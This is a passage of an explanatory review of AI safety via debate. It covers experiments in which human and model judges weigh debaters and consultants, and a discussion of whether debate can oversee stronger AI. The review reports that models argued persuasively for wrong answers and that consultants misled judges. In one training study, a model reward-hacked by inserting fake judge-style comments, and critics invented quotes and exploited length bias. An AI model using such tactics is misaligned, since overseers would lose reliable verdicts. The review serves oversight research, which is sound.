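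1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

To measure judge accuracy, the researchers had each debater argue against a copy of itself on questions that the tournament had not used. Accuracy rose with the debater's rating. The researchers then rated each debater separately on arguing for correct and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. In a debate between copies, the advantage determines how often the judge is right. By the formula above, 76% accuracy corresponds to a lead of about 200 points for the honest side.

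Selection gave both sides sixteen attempts, but the honest side gained more. This is probably because the story contains more good evidence for the correct answer, so an honest debater can keep finding useful lines after a dishonest debater has run out.

The strongest debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-16 sampling. Without help from debaters, the model judge answered 48% of the questions correctly and human judges answered 60% correctly.

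| Judge | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% |
| People | 88% | 78% |

With human judges, the gap was 10 points, the same as in the NYU experiment, although this experiment had different debaters, different judges and a fixed number of rounds. The gap was significant for judges who read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and barely significant for those who asked questions (p = 0.048). The judgements covered only 47 questions, so the gap could be noticeably different on another set of questions.

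Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for how far they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts, since choosing by accuracy would have used the answer key. These judges were, if anything, underconfident. In debates they read without taking part, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. The NYU judges had been overconfident at the top of the scale. Khan and colleagues' scale stopped at 95%, which may have helped their judges avoid this.

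When judges got debates wrong, it was usually because the honest debater made a weak case, often with badly chosen quotes. In consultancies, it was usually because the judge failed to get the important quotes out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues had found the same two leading causes with human debaters and consultants.

### Why consultants became more dangerous

As consultants became more persuasive, the model judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues attribute this to RLHF, which had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers.

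Part of the decline is arithmetic. Let *w* be the share of sessions in which the judge sides with the consultant. It is the average of *h* and *d*, the shares of honest and dishonest consultants whom the judge believes, and accuracy is ½ + ½(*h* − *d*), as before. Since *h* cannot exceed 1, *d* must be at least 2*w* − 1, and accuracy can be at most

½ + ½(1 − (2*w* − 1)) = 1.5 − *w*.

A judge who sides with the consultant 90% of the time therefore cannot be right more than 60% of the time. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the strongest consultants in Khan and colleagues' study more than 90% of the time. The 54% in the table thus reflects both a very trusting judge and a weak procedure. Debate has no such ceiling, because the judge must reject one of the two debaters.

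This means that the size of the decline depends on how gullible the judge is at the start. It does not excuse consultancy, because training a model on human approval also pushes it to raise *w*, and the arithmetic applies to people too.

### Anthropic's first attempt at training

Best-of-N does not change the model. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes how Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic had already tried to train debaters in 2023. In earlier attempts at the company, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan had two copies of Claude 2 each write one argument without seeing the other's.

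The judge, also a version of Claude 2, scored each answer, and the debater's reward was the score for its own answer minus the score for the other one. If answer A led by 2 points, A's argument got a reward of +2 and B's got −2. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge by showing it the correct answers to some of the training questions.

Training made the debaters better at winning, and adding best-of-N sampling improved them further. On 500 questions that neither model had trained on, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions but shown only the question and two answers, stayed at about 67%. The judge who saw the debates was therefore about 6 percentage points more accurate than the blind judge at the start and nearly 11 points more accurate at the end.

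That blind score is surprisingly high, since Khan and colleagues' model judge got 48% without help. Claude 2 may have memorized some of the stories or used clues in the wording of the answers. The high score leaves less room for debate to show a benefit.

The rise to 77.7% also came from better judging, since Radhakrishnan tested each version of the judge on debates by the whole range of debaters. The debaters' skill had no strong effect on accuracy, which Radhakrishnan attributed to the limited ability of the models of the time. This was a reasonable guess but could not be tested then. The most trained judge handled unevenly matched debaters better than the other versions did.

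### Training by self-play at NYU

Arnesen, Rein and Michael studied the problem at NYU in 2024. They tuned the judge first and then kept it fixed, so any later change in accuracy had to come from the debaters.

The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was initially badly calibrated and sided with the consultant 72% of the time before the consultant had any training in persuasion. The researchers tuned it on human judges' verdicts from the NYU experiment and from Khan and colleagues' study, then measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to each debater's name. Tuning made the judge more accurate and better calibrated on both debates and consultancies.

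The debater was a version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, adapted to read texts as long as these stories. It first learned to imitate transcripts of the NYU debaters and of GPT-4 models, then improved by debating copies of itself, with two speeches per side.

For each practice debate, the program picked one side as the target. At each of the target's two turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each, producing four complete debates. The judge read each debate and stated its confidence in the target's answer, and a speech's reward was the average confidence over the debates that followed from it. Each practice debate gave three comparisons between speeches, one at the first turn and two at the second. Using each side of 1,252 questions as the target gave 7,512 comparisons in each of two rounds of training.

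The training method was a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model so that it becomes more likely to write the better of two texts. Ordinary DPO records only which text was better. Arnesen's team also used the size of the difference. If two speeches earned rewards *r*₀ and *r*₁, the model's target was to prefer the first with probability

P = σ(γ(*r*₀ − *r*₁)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)),

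and γ was 7 for debate. If one speech left the judge 80% confident and the other 60%, the target is σ(1.4), or about 80%. If the figures were 62% and 60%, it is σ(0.14), or about 53%, so the model learns little from a difference that may be noise. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from where it started.

The team tried three ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. Using the logarithm of that confidence, which the 2023 experiment had used to score human debaters, produced a slightly weaker debater than using the confidence itself.

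After training, the debater won 67% of its debates against the other versions, up from 31% at the start of self-play. When two copies of it debated, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often than with the untrained version (p < 10⁻⁶), even though the judge had never seen the trained model's speeches before. This was the first time that training models to win debates had made verdicts more accurate without using the correct answers to train the debaters.

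The team trained consultants in the same way. The judge then believed the consultant in about half of sessions, up from 36%, but accuracy did not change. Accuracy had fallen in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and it probably did not fall here because the tuned judge no longer believed most consultants.

The habits the two kinds of model learned may matter more than the 4 points. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the untrained one. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer than its untrained counterpart, although that change was barely significant, and 98% of the quotation in its second speech repeated the first. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a model they had not tuned. Success with the tuned judge and success with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants seem to have learned the weaknesses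 of one particular judge.

Google DeepMind rightly described the gain as modest in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Four points on 433 test questions is about 17 questions. The tiny p-value presumably reflects many measurements on those same questions, so it is little evidence that the gain would hold for other texts or models. The judge also lacked access to the story but was otherwise a far more capable model than the debaters, whereas debate is meant for judges who are less capable than the debaters.

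### Evolving debate strategies

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, asked whether it is better to select debaters for winning or for helping the judge answer correctly. In hidden-story debates on questions from QuALITY-HARD, they improved the instructions given to Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, without training the models themselves.

The researchers began with 35 one-line strategies in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The strategies ranged from "You use logical deduction to win debates" to "You're god". In each generation they competed, the researchers dropped the worse half of each family, and a model wrote new variants of the rest. To check that the selection was effective, the researchers kept the worst members of one family instead of the best. After 20 generations, they tested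 the best 15 strategies on new questions.

One version of the experiment selected strategies for persuasion, rating each by how often it beat others. The other selected for truth, giving pairs of strategies a joint rating for leading the judge to the correct answer. Strategies selected for truth often did better on the questions used for selection. On new questions, the strategies selected for persuasion had a smaller drop in performance in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and question set, with the two drops differing by up to about 14 points. They also often matched or beat the strategies selected for truth on those questions.

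Selecting instructions for truth requires an answer key. Most of the runs used only three to ten questions, which makes it easy to find instructions that happen to suit those questions. With 100 questions, the advantage disappeared for the medium-sized model. This limits the finding to situations with few known answers, though those are the ones that interest oversight researchers.

Reedi and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.892 between a strategy's persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy on new questions. That figure comes from the smallest model and a set of ten questions. It also includes the family of strategies evolved to be bad, which widens the range of scores and makes a strong correlation easier to get. In the example run they publish, strategies from the rationality family led until the last two generations, when the deception family overtook them. They concluded that persuasion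 should not be the only goal, because it can reward deceptive strategies.

### Does greater skill lead to better verdicts?

| Study | How skill varied | Judge's accuracy as debaters improved | Judge's accuracy as consultants improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4, then skilled people | Rose, within the margin of error | Fell, within the margin of error |
| Khan and colleagues | Different models, best-of-N | Rose | Fell |
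| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Training, best-of-N | No strong trend | Not tested |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Self-play training | Rose by 4 points | No trend |
| Reedi and colleagues | Evolved instructions | Rose | Not tested |

Four of the five studies found that better debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate, and none found that they made the judge less accurate. This is decent evidence that, for hidden stories, it is easier to argue for the truth. The evidence on consultants is less consistent, and whether better consultants lower accuracy seems to depend on how trusting the judge is.

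The debaters in these studies were not very skilled, however. Arnesen's team pointed out that in Khan and colleagues' results, the link between skill and accuracy is unclear among the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4. A trend that comes mostly from bad debaters becoming mediocre may reflect basic competence, such as quoting the story at all. It cannot show what happens when a dishonest debater can build a misleading case from true quotes, as some of the human debaters did.

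Debaters can also become more persuasive in ways that have nothing to do with evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge model debates about detective stories they had not read, and found that manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards whichever side used it. Best-of-N and self-play reward whatever convinces the judge, including manipulative rhetoric, and the accuracy gains above already include any effect this had.

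### What has overtaken these results

The models in these studies are now several generations old, so the 76% from 2024 and the 78% from 2023 are not estimates of what current models could do with a hidden story. The methods have also changed since then.

In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, revised best-of-N with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main debater. Khan and colleagues had scored each argument against a placeholder for the opponent's speech. Arcadia Alignment instead sampled up to 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and let each side choose its best move against the other's. On programming, puzzle and proof tasks with no hidden text, adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate than selecting them on the judge's approval alone. Selecting the best critiques as well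 made no detectable difference. If that holds up, most of the benefit comes from having a competent critic, and little comes from the contest between two improving opponents that the 2018 proposal relied on. The group warns that its problems may have been too easy to reveal a benefit.

Google DeepMind has trained models on mathematics through debate with a weaker judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, a second criticises it, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward. (RLAIF is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters, and reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well.) After training, the developers keep only the first model's opening answer.

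The hidden-story studies of 2023 and 2024 assigned each debater a side and measured how often the judge picked the correct one. The 2026 studies instead measure whether the model's own answers improve, which matters more for a system that people will use without a debate.

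## Debate tested where no text is hidden

When the story is hidden from the judge, debaters can quote the relevant lines, but quotes cannot make up for every difference between judges and experts. Someone who cannot program can read a ten-line function and still not know what it returns. Judges may also lack background knowledge that takes years to acquire, or firmly believe something false. In these cases the debaters have to explain or persuade, and the judge has little or nothing like a verified quote to rely on.

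### Code in front of people who cannot program

*NYU code debates update postmortem* describes two 2024 pilots in which the NYU group tried to test a gap in skill using code. Five judges took part in each pilot. They saw a function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function returned. GPT-4 had been told to write plausible wrong outputs. Language models argued for the answers, and the judges could question them and use a search engine. Each person judged two debates and two consultancies, so each pilot produced ten sessions of each kind, all on the same four questions.

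| | Pilot 1: easier questions, GPT-4 Turbo | Pilot 2: harder questions, Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts, consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average credence in the correct answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average credence in the correct answer, consultancy | 82% | 70% |
| Average number of turns, debate | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Average number of turns, consultancy | 7.4 | 8.1 |

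These samples are too small to show whether debate or consultancy is more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, two errors in 20 sessions would both fall among the debates about 24% of the time.

Both errors in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function, which looks like a routine for writing a number in another base. The function subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it, so for the number 8 and base 3 it returns 222. One of the two options was 22, which is 8 correctly written in base 3. The question may have been hard because a debater could defend this wrong answer by describing base conversion accurately.

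Most of the dishonest arguments were much worse. Another function counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", and the input was "Hello world". The consultant who had to defend the wrong answer, 1, claimed that the text met the condition through an "abstract logic". The judge kept asking for a justification, noticed words such as "metaphorically" in the replies, and rejected the answer. In one debate, a model admitted that its own answer was implausible.

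For the second pilot, the team moved to harder questions and to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the instructions hinted at lying. The researchers removed those hints and gave the dishonest side a doctored step-by-step record of the program's run. On easy questions, the model still refused or argued for the correct answer. On hard ones, the honest side made mistakes too. One honest consultant kept repeating a list of intermediate values that had infinity where it should have had 4. The judge still accepted the consultant's answer, which was right, partly because the consultant never changed its evidence. Judges rejected dishonest consultants' answers more confidently than they accepted honest ones, putting an average of 87.5% on the correct answer when the consultant was dishonest and 65.6% when it was honest.

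The team had included consultancy partly to check whether the experiment was valid. The pilots were supposed to imitate a future in which an AI system can exploit people's ignorance, so a dishonest consultant should often have fooled the judge. None of the consultants did this reliably, the same problem GPT-4 had caused in the 2023 experiment. The postmortem therefore calls the setting invalid and says the result does not count against debate.

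That reasoning is sound, but if researchers keep only the settings in which consultancy does badly, debate will tend to beat consultancy there. So to show that debate is useful, they also need to compare judges who see a debate with judges who get no help.

### Nine tasks and a judge working alone

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made that comparison with language models in every role. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, including QuALITY, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge and hid nothing from the judge, and the ninth combined text with images that everyone could see. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

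Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. Whether they were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone depended on the task and the judge (see the next table). In the hidden-article tasks, "alone" means without the article.

| Judge | Debate against the judge alone, article hidden | Debate against the judge alone, nothing hidden (text only) |
|---|---|---|
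| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Judges, even the weakest one, did best when they could read the article. Debate therefore gave them only part of the information they would have gotten from the hidden article.

On the tasks with nothing hidden, the two middle rows matter most for oversight. Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters and had little to learn from them, while Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow their arguments. For the two judges in between, Kenton and colleagues found that debate had a small benefit or none. They acknowledge that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat. A judge who could have solved the problem alone may get it wrong after listening to the arguments.

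The researchers also examined 24 wrong verdicts by the strongest judge, all from debates with nothing hidden. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge had the evidence but made a mistake in reasoning, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. In the human debates on hidden stories, the most common fault was that the honest debater did not show the judge important evidence. More skilful debaters would be less likely to fix the judge's reasoning mistakes than to fix these omissions.

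The other 12 wrong verdicts came from questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Half of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer.

### When the adviser chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also tested more realistic versions of consultancy and debate. In open consultancy, the consultant defends whichever answer it would have given. In open debate, one debater does the same and an opponent defends the other answer. The model chose the correct answer on 88% of the hidden-article questions, 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images.

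Judges mostly believed the consultant in open consultancy, whether or not it had chosen correctly. In open debate, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat more likely to reject a right one. Whether that exchange pays depends on how often the model is right. Let *r* be the share of questions on which its choice is correct. If an opponent raises the judge's accuracy by *g* points when the choice is wrong and lowers it by *l* points when the choice is right, overall accuracy changes by

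(1 − *r*)*g* − *rl*.

When *r* is 84%, debate does better only if *g* is more than 5.25 times *l* (0.84/0.16). When *r* is 71%, *g* needs to be only about 2.4 times *l*. In the experiment, open consultancy was more accurate than debate on the hidden-article tasks, where the model was right most often. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

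If developers use the verdicts for training, more than accuracy matters, because a judge who approves nearly everything the model chooses will also reward its mistakes, and training would reinforce them. The results favour open debate on this point, although Kenton and colleagues did not train any models.

### People who already hold an opinion

Public controversies are a better test of belief bias than invented stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied 68 judges in the United States. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

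The experts were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued for three rounds and answered the judge's questions. They could cite from a collection of reliable sources and misinformation, none of which the judges could open. A citation therefore gave the judge much less assurance than a certified quote did in the NYU experiments. Each judge answered before and after the session.

| Judges' prior views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
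|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was larger among people with mainstream views, at 15 points against 5 for the sceptics. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The leads differed because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. Debate's lead among the sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

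These consultants misled judges far more often than those in the code pilots. The published breakdown implies that judges agreed with about 84% of the consultants who defended the truth and 63% of those who defended a falsehood. Dishonest human consultants in the 2023 NYU experiment had won only 40% of the time. Only 49% of the judges whose first answer was right kept it after their consultant argued against it.

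The judges' confidence also became less reliable after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%.

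The order of the study may have favoured debate. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The first answers in the two conditions were about equally accurate, so the debate judges probably did not know much more about COVID-19. But they had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments, which could account for some of the 10-point lead. The gain from 63.2% to 70.1% is less affected, since it compares answers from before and after the same sessions.

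The conference version of the paper adds human judgements of claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

### Little-known science

People have argued about COVID-19 for years, so most judges had already heard some of the evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). The 507 participants each judged one session. The researchers arranged each condition so that about half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them.

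Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 after it, and 41 of 80 being right before consultancy and 39 after it.

The debate group happened to start 10 points lower, so it had more to correct, which makes its 16-point gain less impressive. After the sessions, debate judges were 9 points ahead of consultancy judges, with a margin of error of about 15 points. If 92 judges guessed at random, at least 53 would be right about one time in eleven. The experiment shows that debate corrected mistaken judges, but it leaves open whether debate made them much better than chance on these questions.

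The researchers also combined individual verdicts by voting. Weighted voting, which gives confident judges more influence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Simple majority voting reached 62.5%, little better than the 61.3% that individual judges in the pooled debate data reached after the debate. Group discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

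Model judges gave mixed results on the same topics, largely because the topics were not obscure to them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% before the debates to 90.4% after. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers also instructed models to hold false beliefs, to imitate misinformed people. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after debate (from 13% to 8%) and more accurate after consultancy (from 11% to 21%), the reverse of the human pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same instructions, improved from 4% to 20% after debate. A model acting out a belief may not respond like a person who holds it, so these results are weak evidence about people.

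### A critic who is better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge could see the whole problem and a proposed solution, which a stronger model had written and argued for. In debate, a copy of that model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The baseline had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it considered wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

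The researchers measured judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because a judge who approves every solution can have high accuracy when most solutions are correct. F1 combines the share of a judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct solutions the judge approves. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for "incorrect" verdicts. If 65% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 65% but a macro-F1 of only 39%.

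Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. One of the three gains shrank from 14 points to 7 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The gains came mainly from judges no longer approving wrong solutions.

Where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was after seeing the solution alone; in the other pairs, the two were about equally good. Judges in the successful pairs worked through the critic's objections, while those in the other two checked the solution less often once a critic had spoken. One judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, treated the objection as an opinion to summarise. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those with one.

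The researchers acknowledge that, with only five pairs, these two conditions are a plausible explanation fitted to the results and not yet a tested rule. The other main finding is firmer: judges were as accurate after reading only the critic's opening as after a full exchange. In the successful pairs, the two versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Someone who needs only a verdict could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the rebuttals.

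A critic's advantage does not always help the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested debate on 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. Each model defended the answer it had reached by itself. Weak judges were right 49.2% of the time after a debate and 57.0% after reading the two models' arguments without any replies. Choosing at random would have given 50%, so on average the debates did not help these judges beat chance.

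The judges scored 19.6% with no help, but comparing against that score exaggerates the benefit of every procedure, because unaided judges had to choose among all the options, while the experts had already narrowed the choice to two for judges who had help.

Jiang and colleagues preferred a third procedure, in which the two models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. Judges scored 62.1% with this procedure. The models ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted the agreed answer. This is a good way to get an answer from two honest experts, which Jiang and colleagues assume the models are. It offers little protection against dishonest experts, which debate is designed to handle. Debate also did slightly better than this procedure when the judge was stronger.

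### Training against a critic

All the experiments above measure verdicts on already trained models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's mathematics study, used the verdicts as training rewards. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read either the solution alone (the baseline) or the solution and the critic's short objections. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

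In the baseline, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it learned to manipulate the judge. It inserted comments written to look like the judge's, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% in the baseline. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the baseline and this result.

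The 2-point gain at the peak matters less than accuracy holding up afterward. Without an answer key, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so they would not know when to stop training.

A rebuttal by the first model did not help with the standard judge, but it did help when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. This fits the finding that rebuttals do not change the verdicts of judges who can check a solution for themselves, and suggests that they matter more for judges who cannot. However, with the weakened judge, the critic invented quotes and falsely accused the other side of misreading the problem.

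Debate also needed a length limit to work. When critics could write as much as they liked, their criticisms grew longer and they soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. The researchers then capped criticisms at between 50 and 150 words. They think that without such limits, critics in debate training learn by default to manipulate the judge. But a cap can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

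### Which gaps show a gain

The results differ less by the subject of the debate than by what the judge lacked and what the researchers compared debate with.

| What the judge lacked | Debate against one adviser | Debate against the judge without help |
|---|---|---|
| The article (model judges, Kenton and colleagues) | Gain | Gain for all but the weakest judge |
| Reliable knowledge about COVID-19 (people) | Gain of 10 points | Gain of 7 points over first answers |
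| Knowledge of little-known science (people) | 9 points ahead, within the margin of error | Gain of 16 points over first answers |
| Ability in mathematics, logic and science (model judges, Kenton and colleagues) | Gain | Small gain, none or a loss |
| Ability to read code (people, NYU pilots) | No gain, with consultants who lied badly | Not tested |
| Ability to check a visible solution (model judges, 2026) | Gain in three of five pairs | Not directly compared |

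The single advisers in the first five rows had to defend a wrong answer about half the time. Debate usually beats a single adviser, with or without a hidden text. Part of its advantage comes from lying advisers misleading the judge, as the COVID-19 study shows most clearly. In the last row, the adviser defended its own solution, and debate helped only where the critic knew something the judge did not.

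Beating the judge's unaided answer is harder. Debate does this most consistently when the judge lacks facts, because the judge can immediately use a fact or quotation that a debater supplies. When the judge lacks skill, the honest debater has to teach enough of it for the judge to recognise a sound argument, and the judge may still fail to apply it, as in the logic puzzles. Debate can also lead the judge to answer wrongly when it would have been right alone.

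The results with human judges are encouraging, but they come from tests on factual claims, where the judges mostly lacked information or had been misinformed. The only test with people who lacked a skill was the NYU code project, which was uninformative because its debaters could not lie well enough.

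## What human debates on hidden stories imply for debate between AI systems

Michael and colleagues concluded in 2023 that debate is a promising way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They acknowledged that people arguing about short stories are only a proxy for such systems. Their conclusion depends on three premises:

1. Skilled people can stand in for highly capable models as debaters.
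2. A judge who has not read a story can stand in for a supervisor who knows less than the system.
3. If judges pick the right answer after debates, training models on those verdicts will make the models honest.

### Knowledge that fits in a quote

In the human debates, judges were usually right after seeing only a few short quotes, because a false claim about a story usually conflicts with some line in it and the software guaranteed that certified quotes were genuine. Khan and colleagues doubt that debate would work without such a guarantee. A dishonest debater could invent a different story that supported the wrong answer, and a judge who had never seen the original could not tell which version was real.

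Both teams expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. Michael and colleagues suggest running the program in debates about code, linking to web pages for open-ended questions, and proposing experiments the judge could run when the science is unsettled. None of these is as convenient as a verified quote. An experiment can take months, and a debater can accurately quote a web page that is wrong. In the COVID-19 study, the sources available to debaters included misinformation.

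Debaters may know things they cannot support with a quotation. Native English speakers know that "a big red balloon" sounds right and "a red big balloon" sounds wrong, but few can explain why. Michael and colleagues worry that debate may not be able to draw out this kind of knowledge, which people and models build up from many examples, or the trained intuition of experts. Khan and colleagues make a similar point about "parametric knowledge", which a model has absorbed in training and cannot easily cite. An honest debater who relies on it may be right but have no evidence to show the judge. The experiments with hidden stories could hardly reveal this problem, because nearly everything the debaters knew about a story came from a text they could quote.

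Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that AI systems are likely to surpass people more by learning facts about the world that people have not learned than by having more computing power. If so, the NYU design, which gave debaters knowledge that the judges lacked, is closer to the real problem than theories that give debaters unlimited computing power. But the knowledge in a short story is unusually easy to pass on to a judge.

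In an online discussion of Khan and colleagues' paper, a critic objected that hidden passages are a narrow test because they assume the AI system and the judge are equally intelligent and differ only in what they have read. The critic also believed that debate had failed on other tasks, and argued that finding a case where debate works well is weaker evidence than choosing an interesting task and then finding that debate works on it.

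One of the researchers largely agreed. The team had spent a few weeks on debates with nothing hidden from the judge before moving to stories. Judges weaker than GPT-4 gained nothing, and when GPT-4 judged its own copies, the transcripts mostly added noise. The researcher considered this weak evidence against debate because the team had not tried for long, but said it would count against debate if a judge one generation behind the debaters gained nothing on tasks where the newer model was much better. Kenton and colleagues ran nearly this test, with Gemini Pro 1.0 judging Gemini Pro 1.5, and found no clear gain when nothing was hidden.

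The criticism also applies to the NYU work, because Bowman's group searched for more promising settings after the 2022 failures, and such a search tends to end at a setting that suits debate.

### Judges with no opinion to defend

The NYU judges began undecided, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that debate might work differently on people with strong opinions or on political and ethical questions. Later studies found that debate also improved the answers of people with mistaken beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges who were less confident beforehand gained about 4 points more than confident ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the concern that undecided judges are the easiest to help.

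Debaters can also exploit habits of the judge that have nothing to do with the topic. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, one side tried to anchor the judge on early information, argued at greater length, used logical fallacies or wrote in professional-sounding jargon. Verdicts moved towards that side, although the evidence in the story had not changed. The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was significant by itself.

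The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so their result applies to rhetoric selected for its effect. Training would select rhetoric in much the same way. But only one side used a technique in each debate, so the study does not show whether the effects would cancel out if both debaters used the same techniques.

### The best lie may not have been told

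The 2018 argument for honesty assumes that both debaters have found their best strategies, and Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would get close to that equilibrium. The NYU experiment instead measured how often judges were right when 19 particular people did the arguing. Let A(*h*, *d*) be the judge's accuracy when the honest side uses strategy *h* and the dishonest side uses strategy *d*. The experiment measured A for the strategies those people happened to use. The theory is about

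max over *h* of min over *d* of A(*h*, *d*),

the accuracy that the honest side can guarantee even if the dishonest side finds its best reply.

In the table below, only the 84% comes from the experiment. The other figures are invented to show two situations that the experiment cannot distinguish.

| Honest side's strategy | Against the lies told at NYU | Against a better lie |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments used at NYU | 84% | 60% |
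| Improved arguments, if debate works | 92% | 90% |
| Improved arguments, if debate fails | 88% | 55% |

If debate works, honest debaters learn to answer the better lie, and accuracy settles at 90%. If debate fails, they find no good answer and keep their old arguments, and accuracy settles at 60%. The human experiment would have produced 84% in both cases.

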